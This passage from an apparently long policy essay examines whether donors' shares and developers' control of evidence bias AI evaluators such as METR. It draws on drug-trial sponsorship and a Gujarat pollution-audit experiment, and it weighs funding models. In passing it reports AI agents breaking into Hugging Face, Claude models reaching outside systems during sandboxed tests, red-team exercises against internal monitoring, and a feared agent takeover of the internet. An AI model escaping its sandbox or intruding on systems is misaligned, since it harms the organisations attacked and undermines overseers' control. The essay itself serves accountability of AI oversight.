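Two months later METR was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that its evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

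METR published two versions of that review, one of Anthropic's original report and one that accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. It recommended the first to readers, whereas an evaluator trying to protect Anthropic would have recommended the second.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the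 company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The review was fairly light because METR based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report and did not yet have the access that Anthropic announced in October.

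In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in November METR challenged the company over that figure. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also found a true figure above two plausible. Using the private data, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's sentence was technically correct, so an evaluator worried about upsetting the company could easily have let it pass.

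METR has therefore been willing to embarrass Anthropic, which counts against a crude version of Gyges's charge. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk in at least four of its five reviews. A sceptic could say that METR criticises Anthropic's reasoning but always approves its conclusion. METR could reply that the conclusion was correct, because the models at the time could not cause a catastrophe. Both explanations fit the reviews so far. Outsiders would learn more from a review in which METR believed the risk was high, because Anthropic would then have a much stronger reason to object.

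### What METR left out

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of them had the right to approve the final report, but each could drop out without public notice until it had approved the release of its confidential information. Each could also redact or anonymise that information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note.

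METR said that it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the study and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend firmly and not very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and said that future assessments should have clearer disclosure rules.

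By METR's own account, its relationships with developers affected both its wording and what it published. Careful researchers drop claims they cannot defend, so those omissions may have been harmless. The companies' option to withdraw silently is more worrying, because a company with something to hide would be the most likely to use it, though in this case all four stayed to the end.

The donors' shares don't explain these compromises well, since METR offered all four companies the same terms. METR's need for access explains them much better. A commenter on the report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". Gyges ranked revocable access as the least of his objections, but METR's own account supports that objection best.

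The November assessment of Anthropic's research speed had similar limits. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact the evidence. METR saw records and interviewed researchers, but it did not ask to try the unreleased models. It thought much of the redacted evidence could reasonably be read in more than one way, so readers had to trust its judgement on the points where experts might disagree. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on commercial grounds.

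### How METR has treated the other developers

If the donors' Anthropic shares were biasing METR, METR should be easier on Anthropic than on other developers. The table shows METR's published work on each company in 2026. It combines METR's list of updates up to 5 November with three reports missing from that list: the Frontier Risk Report, the Hugging Face investigation and the study of Anthropic's research speed.

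| Type of work | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide Frontier Risk Report | Included | Included | Both included |
| Attempt to defeat internal monitoring | March | October | None listed |
| Review of the company's own risk report | March, May, October and November | None listed | None listed |
| Test of a model before release | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None listed |
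| Investigation of an incident | None listed | Break-in at Hugging Face | None listed |
| Study of how much AI speeds up research | November | None listed | None listed |

METR has published more about Anthropic than about any other developer, and much of it is critical. But Anthropic has also given METR more to review. Companies that share little, such as Google and Meta, get less criticism, so the number of critical reports is a poor measure of how strict METR is with each company.

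The two attempts to defeat internal monitoring make a fairer comparison because they were so similar. METR sent one person into Anthropic for three weeks. It did the same at OpenAI, where someone from Redwood Research also took part. METR doesn't seem to have used gentler wording for either company when it summarised the results. It reported "several" new vulnerabilities at Anthropic and "a number of" them at OpenAI.

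METR has also accepted redactions from OpenAI. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, it removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions did not change the evaluation's conclusions or tone. The evaluation came well before Anthropic gave METR its current access, so METR did not adopt this practice for Anthropic.

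The companies' security incidents are harder to compare. METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and published a report in August 2026. METR's president also gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate. Anthropic had four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered all four.

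METR's list of updates includes no report on those four incidents. This is only weak evidence of leniency, because the list also omits METR's OpenAI report. METR's involvement helped uncover one of the incidents. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling material for METR, it discovered that it had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth. Even an evaluator with friends at the company can be useful, because the company has to organize its records before handing them over.

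METR's report on OpenAI may also be easier to check than its November assessment of Anthropic. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a careful reader of the OpenAI report could interpret it about as well as she could, although METR had not published its prompts or code. Readers of the Anthropic assessment cannot do that because of the redactions. However, the subjects were different, and a company would help its competitors much more by explaining how it speeds up its own research than by explaining a security failure.

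None of the other companies is a perfect control, but OpenAI is the best comparison because METR's known donors have fewer obvious ties to it than to Google or Meta. Schmidt Sciences supports METR, and Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google. Moskovitz, who may have given METR money indirectly, made his at Facebook, now Meta.

Some critics suspect METR of a different bias. *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, by flyingpenguin, argues that METR's brief on GPT-5.6 Sol presented an old problem as new, which helped justify giving evaluators deeper access to developers' systems. An evaluator gains work and influence when it concludes that the world needs more evaluation. METR would have that interest whoever its donors were, and it would push METR towards alarming findings rather than reassuring ones.

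### Lessons from drug trials

There is far more evidence about funding and bias in medicine. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and most published trials list their funders, so researchers can sort trials by funder and compare the results.

The best-known comparison is a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials sponsored by the maker were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, one would expect about 76 of 100 sponsored trials to do so.

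The evidence on side effects was less clear. An earlier version of the review, covering 48 studies, found that sponsored trials were less likely to report harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. By 2017 the estimate was too uncertain to show whether sponsorship affected reported harms.

The Cochrane reviewers did not find that sponsored trials were generally worse run, at least on the standard checks of method. The bias probably enters in other ways, such as when a company tests its drug against a weak competitor or leaves a disappointing trial unpublished. In sponsored trials, the conclusions also matched the results less often than in other trials. All three routes (the choice of questions, the wording and non-publication) therefore have close parallels in medicine.

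*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* is a partial exception. It pooled 49 animal studies of statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) and found larger benefits in those without industry funding. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. Chance could just about explain that gap. If the gap is real, industry funding affected how researchers worded their conclusions more than it affected the results they measured.

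Mixed funding may make evaluators less likely to favour a funder. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 industry-funded trials. About 92% of those funded only by industry had results that favoured the sponsor, compared with about 80% of those that also had other funders. This would support METR's preference for many donors. But companies and public funders may choose different drugs to test, so the additional funders may not have caused the difference.

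How much of this applies to a donor with shares depends on what drug sponsors do in the trials they fund. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 statin trials, 95 of which declared industry funding. Only 20 of the 95 explained the sponsor's role, and in 19 of those the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the article.

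As far as outsiders can tell, Tallinn does none of this for METR. He provides a small part of its budget and probably owns about 1% of Anthropic, whereas a drug company expects to keep most of the profit from its drug. He resembles a sponsor mainly in that he helps decide what research gets funded.

Anthropic has more of a drug trial sponsor's other powers. It supplies the model and the free tokens, decides which records METR may see, and can redact the results. It does not pay METR in cash, but it can affect an evaluation at almost every stage where a drug company can affect a trial. For METR, the drug research therefore gives more reason to worry about developers' control of evidence than about donors' shares. The donors' choice of projects is a bigger concern for Epoch AI, which depends heavily on two investor-linked sources.

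The 27% difference in the Cochrane review should not be applied directly to either of them, because it is an average for companies that both paid for research and sold the product being tested. Nobody has made a similar estimate for donors who own a small part of a developer.

### What could settle the question

METR's critical reports do not prove that it is unbiased, because a biased evaluator would publish some critical reports too. In the drug example, 24 of the 100 sponsored trials failed to find that the drug worked, and citing only a few of those could make the sponsors look impartial. Measuring the sponsors' influence requires knowing how many more trials would have had that result without their money.

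Even a large bias would be hard to detect from so few reviews. Suppose, as in the example, that evaluators without investor-donors reach reassuring conclusions 60% of the time, and those with them 76%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 130 reviews from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and because these concern different models and different evidence, treating them as repeated trials would be questionable.

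In a better test, Anthropic would give the same unredacted risk report to METR and to a second team whose donors own no shares in any developer. Each would write its review without seeing the other's. If METR's reviews were consistently milder, its donors would be one possible reason, along with its friendships with Anthropic's staff and its wish to keep its access. To separate these explanations, Anthropic could add a third team with the same ties to its staff but different donors. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Neither is an ideal comparison, because SecureBio specialises in biology and Accenture has commercial reasons to please clients.

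Testing whether donors distort the choice of questions would take a different study. A funder could give an outside researcher all its applications from the past few years, including the rejected ones, with the decisions removed. Independent experts would score the proposals on quality and on how much they might hurt Anthropic. If the funder had rejected threatening proposals more often than equally good harmless ones, that would be evidence of bias. The study would need to rule out ordinary disagreements about strategy, since a funder may think campaigning for a pause is a mistake regardless of what shares its donors own.

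METR could also make its omissions easier to study by publishing yearly counts, for each company, of the claims it dropped at the company's request, the redactions it disputed and the projects the company abandoned. These counts would reveal no trade secrets, and a company with an unusually high number would face questions about it.

Cotra argues that publishing the evidence behind an assessment makes it harder for companies to get away with using "overly-friendly evaluators". An easier test, based on her idea, would not require a second team inside Anthropic. A panel with no ties to the field could read METR's evidence without its conclusions, judge the level of risk, and compare its answer with METR's. The panel could do this now for much of METR's work on OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. For the November assessment of Anthropic, it would first need Anthropic's permission to see the redacted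 evidence.

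## Ways of paying evaluators that weaken the link to developers and donors

Developers and funders could change how evaluators are paid to reduce the risk of bias, even before anyone has measured that bias. The money could come from developers, a common fund or taxpayers. Each source would make evaluators less dependent on donors who own shares in a developer, but more dependent on someone else. The most useful evidence on how much payment arrangements matter comes from factories in India.

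### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator to test whether different terms would make auditors more honest.

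The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, picked at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits.
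- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system, and their auditors told the regulator that 7% of them emitted more particulate matter (soot and dust) than the law allowed. The engineers put the true figure at 59%. The auditors had probably skipped many measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000.

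Under the new system, false reports that a factory had met a pollution standard fell by about 80%, from about 29% of readings to about 5%. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

In Gujarat, some firms audited factories under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The change of terms affected what they reported, whereas arguments about AI evaluators are often about the integrity of particular individuals. The firms were still not fully honest under the new system, since they put 39% of particulate readings just below the legal limit when only 14% belonged there.

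The researchers introduced every part of the system together, so the experiment can't show which part helped most. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work. An auditor assigned at random would skip measurements if the fee did not cover them. An AI scheme that copied only the central pool might get much less of the benefit.

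### Which parts would work for AI

The central pool and the flat fee would be the easiest parts to copy. An evaluator that earned the same fee regardless of its findings would have less reason to please the developer. But the researchers raised the money for their pool themselves, so they did not test a pool funded by the inspected companies, which could threaten to stop paying.

Random assignment would be harder because only a few groups can judge a frontier developer's safety claims, whereas Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms. These groups also specialise. For example, the biosecurity group SecureBio could not easily replace METR in a study of whether Anthropic might lose control of its models. Still, a lottery between two or three qualified teams would stop the developer from choosing the one it expected to be most lenient.

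Repeating a measurement works much better for some evaluations than for others. A second team can rerun a benchmark and compare the scores. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. But no instrument can measure the risk of a catastrophe, so if a second team disagreed with METR about that risk, outsiders would know that at least one of them was wrong but not which.

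Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. The managers of an AI pool could arrange for a developer to switch off part of its monitoring in a test system, or to train a model to hide an unwanted behaviour. An evaluator that missed the fault, or played it down, would lose part of its fee. This would test both skill and candour, though an evaluator might find every planted fault and still understate the overall risk.

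Gujarat's factories also faced harsher penalties than AI developers do. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of them at least once. A developer that gets a bad review mostly risks embarrassment and lost sales, so honest reports alone might change its behaviour less. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. They have nonetheless promoted the findings to the US Environmental Protection Agency as well as to Indian agencies, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

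### Who controls each arrangement

Most of the current ways of paying AI evaluators give developers more control than factories had under Gujarat's new system. The table compares these arrangements as far as their public terms allow.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Anthropic or METR |
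| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic, while Accenture also invests | Anthropic, with Accenture's agreement | Probably either company |
| AI Safety Fund | Developers and philanthropists | The fund | The fund, or contributors who stop paying |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | The government | The government, or a developer that can withdraw access |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Probably each company |

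### Embedded evaluators and direct payment

The first two arrangements grew out of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, partly because AI had begun to help build its own successors. He was also worried because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he thought a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

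As a first step, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host embedded evaluators. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other developers.

The proposal mainly improves access, but evaluators still need someone to pay their staff. Of Anthropic's first two embedded evaluators, METR refuses developers' money and Accenture accepts it. Neither funding arrangement makes them much like the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor. This was one of Gyges's objections to METR as an embedded evaluator.

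Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A proposal can be good even if the person making it stands to gain, but Karpf's question is harder to dismiss for the choice of evaluators, because the leading developer would be picking the people who decide whether it has kept its promises.

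Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. It will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Together, that is at least $400 million a year if spread evenly, or about a fifth of what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. Few donors could match that, though evaluations of Claude may receive only part of the money because the companies describe it as an investment in building capacity.

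Accenture was already one of Anthropic's most important business partners. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Amodei said tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and called this "our largest ever deployment" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*). Anthropic said the companies also planned products for banks, hospitals and government agencies.

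Accenture has at least two reasons to be lenient. Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and Accenture earns money by helping other companies use Claude. If its evaluators concluded that Claude was unsafe, those clients would want to know why Accenture had recommended it. American law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, because such sales give auditors more to lose from an honest report.

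Accenture also has a partnership with OpenAI. TechInformed reported that, eight days before the Anthropic deal, Accenture had agreed to give tens of thousands of its staff ChatGPT Enterprise. Having partnerships with both developers gives Accenture less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it could still want frontier AI as a whole to look safe enough to sell.

The deal might still satisfy Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not depend on it financially, because Accenture has many other clients. It would probably not meet the AI Evaluator Forum's proposed terms, which exclude evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. The forum's test is better here because a company can badly want to keep a client even if it could survive without it.

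Anthropic has acknowledged the weakness of this arrangement, writing that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that the money should come from pooled or government sources. It will pay Accenture directly because neither source exists yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Small pooled and government funds do exist, but neither kind could pay for work on this scale.

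Anthropic could reduce the problem now by putting several years of fees into an account it does not control and giving up the right to cancel them. In a partial precedent from 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree that clients would pay upfront. A developer that had already paid could not withhold the fee after a bad result, but it could still decline to renew the contract. Paying in advance also would not change Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

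Having developers pay evaluators directly almost eliminates the shared-donor problem, because a company like Accenture does not need grants from Jaan Tallinn or Coefficient Giving. But the payer then has a much larger and more direct interest in the results than a donor would, since Anthropic owns all of the product that it will pay Accenture to test. Apollo Research may be right that developers should pay a fair price for evaluations, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that someone other than the developer should hold the money and choose the evaluator.

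### A common fund

The AI Safety Fund is an early attempt to pool contributions. The Frontier Model Forum launched it in October 2023 with more than $10 million in initial commitments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did philanthropists including Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the Packard Foundation. The fund pays for research, including work on how to test frontier models.

Pooling the money in the fund makes it hard for a contributor to take its share back from a researcher whose findings it dislikes. But the fund does little to separate evaluators from investors in developers, because a researcher with a grant from it gets money from two of Anthropic's early investors, Tallinn and Schmidt, as well as from Anthropic itself. METR probably could not take such a grant without breaking its own rule against developers' money.

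The fund is also far smaller than the Accenture deal. It awards research grants rather than paying for regular inspections of particular companies, so it is closer to a shared research budget than to Gujarat's central pool.

A pool that could pay for regular inspections would need a steadier income, which could come from a compulsory levy on developers' revenue. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $17 million, or $68 million over a year at that rate. The yearly amount is close to the $71 million in commitments that METR reported for six months, and it would come from only one developer.

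Voluntary contributions would give each developer some power over the pool. If five developers each provided a fifth of the money, any one could cut the budget by 20% by leaving. The pool's managers might therefore avoid an evaluator that one of the five particularly disliked. A legally required levy would remove that threat, though developers could still lobby to lower the rate.

The pool would also need independent managers. If the developers ran it together, they might all prefer lenient evaluators, even though no single company could pick its own. If the field's existing grantmakers ran it, many of the same people would still be choosing the evaluators. The managers could come from professions such as aviation safety or financial auditing and take technical advice from AI specialists. They would have to keep the pool's reserves out of AI shares, or an evaluator's income could again depend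 on the value of the companies it tests.

A well-run levy would greatly reduce evaluators' dependence on shared donors, but it would make them dependent on the managers of the pooled money. An evaluator that lost the managers' confidence might have no other source of funding, especially if donors had stopped giving because they thought the levy had solved the problem.

### Public money

Governments can test models themselves, hire outside experts for particular jobs or give grants to independent evaluators. Testing in-house lets specialists use classified information, for example about biological weapons, and means developers don't pay them. But it is expensive and does less to build up a range of outside evaluators who can disagree with one another.

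Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself and also helps fund METR. METR says the European AI Office pays it for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. This advice helps a regulator judge every developer's work, so METR can provide it without any one company's cooperation.

Public funding removes more of the shared-donor problem than any other arrangement in this section, because governments usually have no stake in a developer and no social ties to the people who run one. But some governments do invest in AI companies, and a firm linked to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund was the largest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares. A grant from such a government would recreate the conflict of interest.

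Public funding makes evaluators dependent on politicians. The American institute that tests frontier models dropped "safety" from its name under the Trump administration, and a new minister could redirect or close a public evaluator just as quickly. A government may also want a developer to build data centres in its country or supply its armed forces, and a damaging report about that developer could make either harder. Long-term funding set by law and a right to publish without a minister's approval would help, though a determined government could repeal both.

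Public money does not guarantee evaluators access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means in practice. An evaluator with a secure public budget may still have to negotiate for weeks to get information that a bank supervisor could demand.

Public funding would also do little about friendships and job moves, because governments need the same specialists as everyone else. But governments can impose rules on those specialists, such as a one-year ban on joining a developer after evaluating it, without the developer's consent.

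### The White House accord's auditors

The American government has so far relied on promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, but the accord gave no dates.

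The deadlines were set in early December, after a meeting with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same date, each will form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

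Anthropic may not have to change much, since it already works with three outside evaluators. It says it is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. The deadline could matter more for a company with no regular outside evaluator. But four weeks is a short time to find a qualified one, and a company in a hurry may turn to a consulting firm it already employs.

An auditor that a company hires doesn't need donors, so the accord weakens the shared-donor problem as much as the Accenture deal does. It also creates the same dependence on the client. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves", which fits letting them hire their own auditors.

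The arrangement looks a lot like Gujarat's old system, but with fewer safeguards. On paper, Gujarat's auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Their reports were still badly wrong. None of the five commitments that the White House published in December sets similar rules for AI auditors.

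The accord could lead to stronger rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law covering risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

A law could stop a developer from dismissing an evaluator after a bad report, which no voluntary agreement can guarantee. But the law would also have to specify who chooses the evaluator and who holds the money. Gujarat, for example, made its audits compulsory in 1996 but let the factories choose and pay their own auditors.
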